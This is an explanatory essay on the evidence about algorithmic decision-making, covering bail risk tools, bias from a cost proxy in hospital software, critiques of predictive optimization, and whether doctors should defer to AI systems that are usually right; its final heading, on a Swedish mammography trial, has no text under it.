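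A later analysis of the same data supports a narrower use of algorithms. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where judges make such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make all the decisions depended on how jail was weighed against misconduct.

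### Judges with an algorithm

In the New York simulation, the court does whatever the algorithm recommends. Real judges mostly get advice, and following only some of it can change how many people are jailed as well as how many failures are prevented. Suppose r is 10%, so the predicted number of failures falls from 105 to 75, but the court uses the algorithm only as an adviser. The judges accept 100 of its 150 recommendations to jail somebody they would have released, but only 20 of its 150 recommendations to release somebody they would have jailed. The extra jailings prevent 30 failures and the extra releases add 2, for a total of 77. The court achieves nearly the whole predicted gain, but it jails 380 people instead of 300.

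Advice can also push judges the other way. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, a recommendation can change many decisions without making anyone's predictions more accurate.

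Testing whether advice improves judges' decisions requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. The judges received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a random selection of cases and decided the rest without them.

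Randomization avoids the selective labels problem for this comparison, even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Some unknown number of defendants, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and because the groups were formed by chance, N is about the same in both. If judges without advice give signature bonds to 560 of these people and judges with advice give them to 580, the number given cash bail needlessly falls from N − 560 to N − 580, a reduction of 20 whatever N is.

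In the actual trial, the advice made no statistically significant difference. Judges who received it imposed needless cash bail about as often as judges who didn't, and gave signature bonds about as often to people who went on to offend. The result was the same for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that advice would help most if judges saw the PSA only when a defendant's scores were relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence, but even this would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

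One reason for the null result is that the advice changed few decisions. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), judges who didn't see the recommendation agreed with it in 70% of cases, and judges who did see it agreed in 76%. They imposed cash bail in 25% of cases without the advice and 26% with it. Judges who saw the recommendations rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

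Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer from the null result that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. That seems fair for the PSA as an adviser in Dane County, but it is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, around 40% of those enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, and the final results are still to come.

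Weaker evidence is a little more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk assessment tools were associated with less incarceration and less reoffending. They call the reductions small, though the odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which would lower a jailing rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool may be changing other policies at the same time.

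### Judges against the advice they get

Dane County's trial compares judges who have a tool with judges who don't. A court that already has a tool may be more interested in whether its judges improve decisions by overruling it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

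Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they worked out what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Counting the overrides that went wrong would not have been enough, because a judge who overrides the tool simply to release more people than it recommends will have more failures, however good she is at spotting risk.

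To do that, they needed to know how often all the defendants below a given score would fail, including those whom judges had jailed. They estimated this from the differences between judges. Among people with low scores, for example, one judge might release 85% and another 95%, and the trend in failures across judges suggests what would happen if all were released. Unlike the simple comparison of two judges on one corridor, this method doesn't assume that all judges are equally good at spotting risk.

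At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (missing court or being rearrested) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The published article by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

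The better judges released people at similar rates to their colleagues and had similar experience and politics, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also used the recorded facts in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' rulings from the recorded facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitations of them. The better judges outperformed theirs, so they were apparently getting something useful from information the records lacked.

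The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

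This analysis assumes that judges try to minimize misconduct at their chosen release rate, as the law in that city directs. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only new violent crimes. A greater worry is that there were only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The better group therefore contains about six, and what those six have in common may not hold elsewhere.

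### Skill and severity

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA would have done in Dane County on its own. They concluded that it "may underperform" the judges, mainly because it would impose more needless cash bail. This seems to contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

The counts from the hearings without advice help explain it. In those 943 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people, or 36%, while the judges imposed it on 238, or 25%. Judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond.

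We know how the 195 behaved. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 60 of them offended. The tool would then have imposed needless cash bail on the other 135. It would have spared at most 89 people needless cash bail, so it would have added at least 135 − 89 = 46 needless cash bails, however the 89 would have behaved. The effect on offending is less certain. The tool would have imposed cash bail on the 60 who offended, but it would have given signature bonds to the 89, and anywhere from none to all of them might have offended. The change in the number of offenders on signature bonds could be anywhere from a fall of 60 to a rise of 29.

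Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a signature bond for somebody who offends. If it is w times as bad, the tool's net harm in its best case is 46w − 60, so the tool is worse overall once w exceeds about 1.3. Below that, the data can't show whether the tool is better or worse, because in its worst case it makes more of both errors.

In the real analysis, the judges did better than the tool if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who offends. At lower values the result is ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The tool's overall error rate for non-white defendants was also significantly higher than the judges'.

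The tool's severity explains much of this. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of people will almost inevitably recommend it needlessly more often than judges who impose it on 25%, though it might still rank defendants by risk better than they do. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's existing recommendations, which depend on Dane County's own release conditions matrix. A more lenient matrix with the same scores might have done better.

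The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Place | What the researchers compared | Share jailed or given cash bail | Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | A new algorithm with judges alone | Same | Simulation from past cases | Up to 24.7% less crime |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Judges overriding a tool with the tool alone | Same | Past cases, assigned to judges almost at random | 90% of judges did worse than the tool |
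| Dane County | Judges with the PSA and judges without it | 26% and 25% | Randomized trial | No significant difference |
| Dane County | The PSA alone with judges alone | 36% and 25% | Upper and lower bounds from the trial data | More needless cash bail |

These results are compatible with one another. It is quite possible that a well-built algorithm could beat New York's judges, that most judges in another city make bad overrides, and that Dane County's judges gain nothing from the PSA.

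The tools also differ. The PSA is a simple points score, while the New York algorithm can pick up complicated patterns in its data. This may not explain the difference in results, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Machine learning does best with rich data such as images or text, and court records typically contain only a few facts about each defendant. More powerful software doesn't guarantee better bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model well behind today's best, and it was also harsher than the judges.

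Dane County's judges may also be better than New York's, or have easier cases. A predicted gain depends on how well the judges already decide, so the same tool could improve decisions in one courthouse and worsen them in another.

### What each kind of evidence supports

A decent AUC is a reason to compare a tool with judges. It can't show a gain by itself, because it involves no baseline.

A careful simulation compares the algorithm with current practice, so it supports the first premise of the argument for adoption, that the system should do better. A forecast gain as large as New York's is a good reason to pay for a trial. But the 24.7% figure is the top of a range, and it comes from simulating one algorithm in one city, deciding without judges. A county that cites it when adopting the PSA to advise judges is relying on evidence about a different tool used in a different way.

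The study of overrides has more direct consequences, at least for the city where it took place, because the court there already has the tool and the evidence is about its own judges. The findings support limiting overrides more tightly there, or training judges better in which facts to ignore. They give much less support for buying the tool in a court that doesn't have one. Such a court needs to know whether judges do better with the tool than without it, and Angelova and colleagues didn't compare the two.

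A randomized trial tests the second premise, that the gain will hold in use. Unless the final data look different, the Dane County result is a reason not to use the PSA to advise judges there in the hope of more accurate bail decisions. Other counties planning to use the PSA this way should lower their expectations. A county building its own model to replace judges in some cases can learn less from the trial, because no defendant in it got a decision from the tool alone.

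That county could run its own trial. The unknown in all these forecasts is r, the failure rate of people whom judges would jail and the algorithm would release, and a court can measure it by releasing some of them. Judges would rule as usual, and the court would then release a random third of the 150 people whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would release. If r is 10%, about 5 of those 50 should fail, and if it is 40%, about 20 should. The trial could therefore distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one, but not an r of 25% from one of 30%. Nobody would go to jail because of the experiment, but the public would bear the risk of the extra releases.

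## Is the measured outcome the one that matters?

Suppose the county runs its trial and finds that the algorithm's choices lead to fewer failures than the judges' own. That would support the first two premises of the argument for adoption, but not the third, that the measured outcome is what the decision is for. The trial measures the same outcomes the algorithm predicts, missed hearings and new arrests. A system can do well in such a trial even if the outcomes it predicts capture the goal badly.

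Finding a mismatch between the measured outcome and the goal requires a separate measure of the goal. The best-known study of the problem, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), had one.

### Costs in place of health

Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

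The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy because sick people usually cost more. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little sign of racial bias.

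The hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients at the same percentile had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce how much care Black patients receive. The software didn't use race as an input, but an accurate prediction of spending reproduces any inequality in spending.

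The researchers estimated the size of the gap by simulating a swap of healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing only the target has a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new algorithms with the same method and data but different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients each scored highest.

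| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three look like reasonable ways to find patients who need help, and they differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they identify. Yet choosing one over another can nearly double the share of selected patients who are Black.

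The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84%.

### A bad proxy or a bad goal

People usually say the health system wanted to help the sickest patients but measured sickness badly. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may instead have wanted to cut its spending, without caring much whose health improved. Cost would then have been a fairly good proxy, and the problem would have been the goal itself.

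A bad proxy and a bad goal need different remedies. A developer can replace a bad proxy, as this manufacturer started to do. If the goal is bad, a better proxy only helps the organization pursue it more efficiently, so critics have to argue with the people who set the goal. The manufacturer's cooperation suggests that it had made a mistake about the proxy, but its customers may have had other aims. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. Even for that purpose, total cost was a doubtful target, because these programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care.

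*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) offers the more mundane explanation that hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so cost data is what they have.

Bail tools have a similar problem because they use arrests to measure crime. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. The police arrest half of the offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they are no more likely to offend. Collecting more arrest data would not help. Missed hearings, which made up most of what the New York bail forecast counted as crime, are a safer outcome to predict because the court sees who turns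 up.

Even a complete record of crime could be the wrong target. The public wants less crime, but a police force that predicts crime accurately may just witness more of it and make more arrests.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a mismatch between target and goal is one of seven flaws common to predictive optimization systems. They define these as systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome and make decisions about individuals based on the prediction. This definition is slightly narrower than the one in the textbook on fairness, which shares two authors with the paper. It excludes software that imitates past judgments. It also excludes software that sends police patrols to particular areas, because that software doesn't make decisions about individuals. A simple points score like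 the PSA is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues treat the definition as an ideal type, so the more closely a system fits it, the more strongly their criticisms apply.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 sources, including news reports, papers from a major machine-learning conference, and data-science contests with large prizes, and found 47 possible applications. They chose eight based on how seriously the decisions affect people and how widely organizations use the software, leaving out any that were no longer in use or had too little documentation. One is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending. Another is ImpactPro, which they identify as the health software in the Obermeyer study. The other six predict child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide and life-insurance risk.

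The developers mostly claim that their systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues make seven criticisms of these claims:

1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her.
2. The target rarely matches what people care about. An employer who hires salespeople for their predicted sales ignores how they treat customers and colleagues.
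3. The training data rarely match the place of use. In some areas that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to jail too many people.
4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple model with two of them did almost as well.
5. Systems perform differently for different groups, and technical fixes can't remove the difference.
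6. Giving people a proper chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need a beating to send them a message, and it isn't hard to guess the right answer.

The criticism about groups rests partly on a mathematical result. Suppose a tool labels people high-risk or low-risk, and in every group 60% of those labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low-risk. If it labels 500 of the 1,000 people in one group high-risk, it wrongly flags 200 of the 600 who won't reoffend, or 33%. If it labels only 200 of the 1,000 people in another group high-risk, it wrongly flags 80 of 720, or 11%. The tool can't equalize these error rates unless its labels correspond to different reoffending rates in different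 groups. This is a real problem, but a judge whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups would have it too.

Wang and colleagues checked whether each of the seven criticisms applied to each of the eight applications, and found some evidence in all 56 cases. In more than half of them the evidence is only partial, because it comes from a similar product or from their own analysis. For Velogica, the life-insurance tool, it is partial for all seven criticisms. They attribute this to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. That is plausible, but an argument that a product probably has a flaw is still weaker evidence than a test that finds it. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a blog post about the project, they read more than 100 papers on the failings of such systems and picked the criticisms because they bear on developers'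 claims. So the study is good evidence that these flaws are common, but much weaker evidence of how large they are in a typical system.

It also leaves out the baseline. A tool can fall well short of its developer's claims and still make better decisions than the officials it would replace. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. They suggest alternatives such as simpler models, a larger supply of the scarce resource, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, although they doubt lotteries would suit bail.

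Wang and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that developers and adopters should have to show that a new system isn't harmful, whereas at present critics have to show that it is. Developers and adopters would answer 27 questions about the seven flaws, and a project would stop if its developers couldn't answer satisfactorily. Justifying this requirement takes less evidence than justifying a ban. If a flaw is common and serious, it makes sense to require a county to check for it before using a system to jail people, even if many systems would pass.

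The thesis became narrower between draft and publication. Wang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2022 draft that the problems with predictive optimization "render it presumptively illegitimate", but in the version published in 2024 that they "cause it to fail on its own terms". The introduction to the 2023 draft already used the later phrase, and that draft connected the two ideas through the minimum condition that a system must do what its developers say it does, because the public accepted it on that understanding. The published version kept the demand about the burden of proof.

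The published wording fits the evidence better. The seven criticisms are mostly about whether systems deliver what their developers promise. Legitimacy also depends on whether the people using a system have the standing to decide, and they could lack that standing even if the system delivered everything promised.

### Who will do badly and who can be helped

A system can direct help to the wrong people even if its target is a perfect measure of the problem. Suppose a court can afford caseworkers for 100 defendants, to make reminder calls and arrange lifts. Without help, 60 of its 100 high-risk defendants would miss court, as would 30 of its 100 medium-risk defendants. Many of the high-risk group are homeless and hard to reach, so caseworkers would only reduce their missed hearings from 60 to 55. Those in the medium-risk group who miss court mostly forget, and caseworkers would reduce their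 missed hearings from 30 to 12. Even if every risk prediction is correct, a court that helps the highest-risk defendants prevents 5 missed hearings, when it could have prevented 18 by helping the medium-risk group.

Statisticians write Y(0) for what happens to a person without the intervention and Y(1) for what happens with it. Here, each equals 1 if the person misses court and 0 otherwise. Given the facts X in someone's record, a risk score estimates

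E[Y(0) | X]

while the court needs to know how much the caseworker would reduce that risk:

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

The risk is 0.6 for the high-risk group and 0.3 for the other, but the reductions are 0.05 and 0.18.

Prediction is sometimes enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues borrow an example from Jon Kleinberg and others, in which someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella works for anyone out in the rain, so the person needs only a weather forecast. A doctor choosing a drug, however, needs to know whether this patient would do better with it than without it. Jail is fairly similar to the umbrella, since it stops almost anybody from missing court or offending in the community, at least until the trial, so bail researchers can reasonably concentrate on prediction. Supervised release, in which defendants go home under conditions such as electronic monitoring, is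 more like the drug, because a judge needs to know whether it would make a difference for the particular defendant.

Liu and colleagues studied Cook County, which includes Chicago, where PSA scores were used to recommend supervised release. Supervision seemed to reduce missed hearings slightly more for riskier defendants, so there was some reason to base recommendations on risk. But at similar levels of risk, it helped white non-Hispanic defendants more than others. Recommending supervision for the defendants it helps most would therefore probably put relatively more white defendants under supervision. Whether this would be a privilege or a burden depends on whether supervision brings support or mainly surveillance. Liu and colleagues don't think the data are good enough to recommend a policy.

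A programme for unemployed Americans scored people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and employment services. Researchers built a model that predicted the length of claims better than earlier models, but found that its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Making the predictions more accurate would therefore have done little to improve the choice of whom to train.

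Wang and colleagues say they have found no real case in which prediction alone identifies the best intervention. The 2025 paper, which all four co-wrote with many others, is less sweeping. It gives the example of a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a large cash payment. If the payment works for nearly everyone, predicting who needs it may be enough. Trials can also show that a programme built around predictions works as a whole. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. But a study of a dropout-warning system in Wisconsin schools found weak effects or none.

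An office may also have good reasons to help those at greatest risk even if others would benefit more. Many people think the worst off have the strongest claim to help, and an office can defend giving them priority on that ground. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit, since nobody can observe the same person both with help and without it. But the office shouldn't assume that those at greatest risk will always benefit most. The hospitals in the Obermeyer study assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most from the programme. Changing the target from cost to illness measures need better but doesn't test that assumption.

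### What a threshold assumes

Any cut-off on a risk score implies a view about which errors are worse. Let *a* be the harm of jailing someone who would have turned up and stayed out of trouble, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who then fails. If a defendant's chance of failing is *p*, the expected harm of jailing her is (1 − *p*)*a* and that of releasing her is *pb*. Jail does less expected harm only if

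*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The cut-off should be 50% if jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who then fails, and 75% if needless jail is three times as bad. A court that jails everyone with a risk above 20% acts as if a failure were four times as bad as needless jail. That is hard to defend when most failures are missed hearings and the defendant is legally innocent. The formula leaves out the harm of jailing people who would have failed, and counting it would raise the cut-off.

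Wang and colleagues note that for most applications there is no consensus on how to weigh the two errors. Officials may choose a weighting without noticing. A decision matrix for the PSA has circulated widely among American courts, and Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

Sometimes the cut-off is the point where the money runs out. The value judgments are then made in setting the budget and choosing the rule for sharing it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two such rules. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed portion of the budget.

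Moon and Guha apply both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, with families taking priority over single adults and permanent housing for only 5% of people in shelters. Under strict ranking, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, because refugee claimants are more likely to be in families. Their chances are about 26% higher, even though the rule does not use refugee status. If families get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the advantage falls to 13%. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily. The drawback of this split is that three in ten places go to people whom the policy treats as less vulnerable.

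The absolute gap under strict ranking is about one percentage point, which officials might reasonably think is small. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for housing are more likely to notice the ratio, which can become very large under strict ranking as places become scarcer. They don't reject prioritization, and neither measure of the gap seems obviously right. The two rules treat people quite differently even with the same information about them, so better measurement would not help a city choose between the rules.

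### Human decision-makers have vague goals too

Much of this criticism also applies to officials who decide without an algorithm, and their goals can be harder to find out. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) studied how American housing authorities decide who gets help with rent. The authorities mostly use priority categories, and they put veterans ahead of households that spend an especially large share of their income on rent. Helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities may have meant to put veterans first, and there are respectable arguments for doing so, but they seldom gave their reasons. If they had needed to choose a target for an algorithm, they would have had to say what the money was for.

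Wang and colleagues call this analysis insightful but doubt that the faults are inevitable. Well-designed formulas that an official can work out by hand do about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks, so rules don't have to be crude. Governments could also test their rules, but they rarely do because such tests are slow and expensive.

An explicit target makes errors easier to find. Many American cities used a scored interview called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get housing first. Evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and that some groups fared worse, and its developer said cities should phase it out. Unwritten judgements about who deserves housing are much harder to evaluate and can't be formally withdrawn. The doctors in the Obermeyer study did little to correct the software's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme,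 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. But this doesn't show how the doctors would have chosen without the software, because they were responding to its scores.

Outsiders can recognize a bad goal from an algorithm's target only if they know what the target is. Most widely used algorithms are proprietary, and Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to this one. A hospital that buys a score called "risk" may not realize that it means expected spending. Before adopting such a system, the hospital can ask the developer what the score predicts and check the scores for a sample of old cases against something closer to the goal, such as how ill the patients were.

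## When should a professional defer to a system that is usually right?

Suppose a hospital has made those checks, and its system predicts the right thing more accurately than its doctors do. A doctor sees nothing wrong on a scan that the system has flagged as cancer. She can defer, acting on the system's verdict instead of her own, or she can override it. Doctors already make similar choices about laboratory tests and specialists' reports, and researchers have now run good trials of what happens when the advice comes from software.

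### The duty to follow a better judge

A general practitioner who can't interpret an MRI scan should accept the reading of a specialist who can, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, apply the same reasoning to software. If a system outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, it takes over the specialist's role, and both doctors should align their verdicts with the system's. This duty is prima facie, so weightier considerations can override it. A doctor might be excused, for example, if medical judgment includes practical know-how that nobody can encode, or if patients have a right to opt out of AI-assisted care.

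Bjerring and Busch mainly argue that this duty conflicts with shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient pool their information and deliberate together. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor enters her details into a deep learning network trained on the records of millions of people. The network estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. It is far more accurate than any human expert, but it relies on hundreds of variables in combinations that no researcher can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can only cite the network's record. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why Mary's choice scored so low.

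### Trust without understanding

A doctor who doesn't understand how a system works may still have good reason to believe its results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this view with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in trusting a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an oncologist using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses doesn't need to know how it arrives at a dose, provided there is enough evidence that it is reliable.

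That evidence comes from four sources. Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data. They check that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model. They look at how well similar methods have worked before, and experts in the field give their own assessment.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that software for explaining a network could replace this evidence. Such software might draw a decision tree or colour in the parts of an image that mattered most, but someone would still have to show that its explanation is faithful to the network. Even a faithful explanation can mislead; for example, a red patch on a lung scan shows where the important features are but not what they are, and doctors tend to assume they are the ones they would have looked for. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes this problem,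 though he thinks that better tools could reduce it and that doctors often need explanations.

Reliabilism leaves open how reliable a system must be, and being right "most of the time" would be a poor standard for chemotherapy. A system can also be more reliable in one hospital than in another, as Durán and Jongsma say happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen. Once a system outperforms the experts, their assessment should count for less, so data on patient outcomes matter more.

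Lange (2025) worries in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems may give no warning when a case is beyond their competence, whereas human specialists often hesitate or contradict themselves. This is truer of image classifiers than of today's chatbots, which do express doubt, though not always when they should. A doctor therefore needs to know which patients the system has been reliable for, as well as how reliable it is overall.

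With that information, she has about as much reason to trust the system as she has to trust many drugs. Doctors often prescribe medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how they fared. But a doctor can give Mary the same kind of information about a properly tested AI system, including how often it was right about women of her age. The doctor can't tell Mary which facts about her produced the 92% figure, but that matters more for Mary's choices than for whether she should believe the figure.

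### When the doctor knows something the system doesn't

AI preemptionism, as Lange calls it, is the view that a superior system's verdict should replace the doctor's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Its main support is the track-record argument, which draws on Joseph Raz's work on authority. If a source is reliably better than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate.

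Suppose a doctor and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients. The doctor gets 200 wrong and the system 100. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 260 patients. The system is right about 180 of these and the doctor about 80. A doctor who always defers makes 100 errors, while one who sides with the system in a random half of their disagreements makes about 150.

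But suppose that in 60 of the 260 disagreements the doctor has information the system lacks, such as that a shadow on the scan is a scar from an operation not recorded in the file. If she is right in 45 of those 60 cases, overriding the system in them and deferring in the rest reduces the total to 70 errors, fewer than she or the system would make alone. The system's average accuracy isn't enough reason to defer to it in those 60 cases, because it is missing relevant information.

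Lange's own rule allows for this. A doctor should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been tested
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account

Otherwise the doctor should defer. Lange presents this as an alternative to preemptionism because it treats the system's verdict as only one weighty reason among others, but in a routine case she should do the same thing on either view. Her disagreement alone is not one of the listed exceptions unless she is about as reliable as the system.

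A system's advantage over professionals can shrink when they have more information about the case. Bjerring and Busch cite a study in which a system for deciding who needed referral for eye disease had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap narrowed considerably when clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. Bjerring and Busch set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than any doctor. The duty to defer that they describe depends heavily on that assumption. Software can already read an entire medical file, but the file leaves out anything that nobody recorded.

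A doctor can also be wrong about whether she has information the system lacks. Most of the judges who overrode a bail tool did worse than the tool, and presumably many of them thought they had noticed something it had missed. Lange suggests checking this by giving the system the missing fact and running it again. If the system still reports cancer after taking the scar into account, the doctor has much less reason to override it.

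### From diagnosis to treatment

Even a certain diagnosis doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects that only a real infection would justify. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, but they disagree about whether delayed treatment or unnecessary antibiotics are the worse danger.

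Patients' values differ too. Holm gives the example of Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would prevent her from doing something she cares about deeply, or because it conflicts with her religion. A doctor can't tell from statistics about the treatment whether that is a good enough reason. A system that ranks treatments also needs a definition of success. If it ranks them by how long patients live, deferring to it would not suit a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma therefore recommend that systems show several suitable treatments with their risks, and that doctor and patient discuss them.

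So the duty to defer might cover the estimate that Mary's risk is 92%, but it doesn't cover the decision about her operation. Bjerring and Busch accept that a patient's values can override a recommendation. They object that she can't make an informed choice without knowing why her preferred treatment scored so low. This seems too strong as a general claim. If one treatment works for 80% of patients like her and the other for 30%, she can weigh those figures against the side effects without knowing the reasons for them. An explanation matters most when it might change the figures for her. For example, the second treatment might score badly because many patients stop taking the tablets, and Mary might be sure that she wouldn't.

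Patients also differ in how much they want to know. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) compare the doctor to a car mechanic (this is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who imagined Hannah). A mechanic who refused to explain a diagnosis when asked would be acting wrongly, but a customer may also leave the car and collect it later without asking for an explanation. Holm and Ploug think doctors should likewise have an explanation available but needn't press it on everyone. They also reject the idea that an explanation succeeds if it wins the patient's trust, since a doctor could win trust by mentioning only the reassuring facts.

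### The Swedish mammography trial

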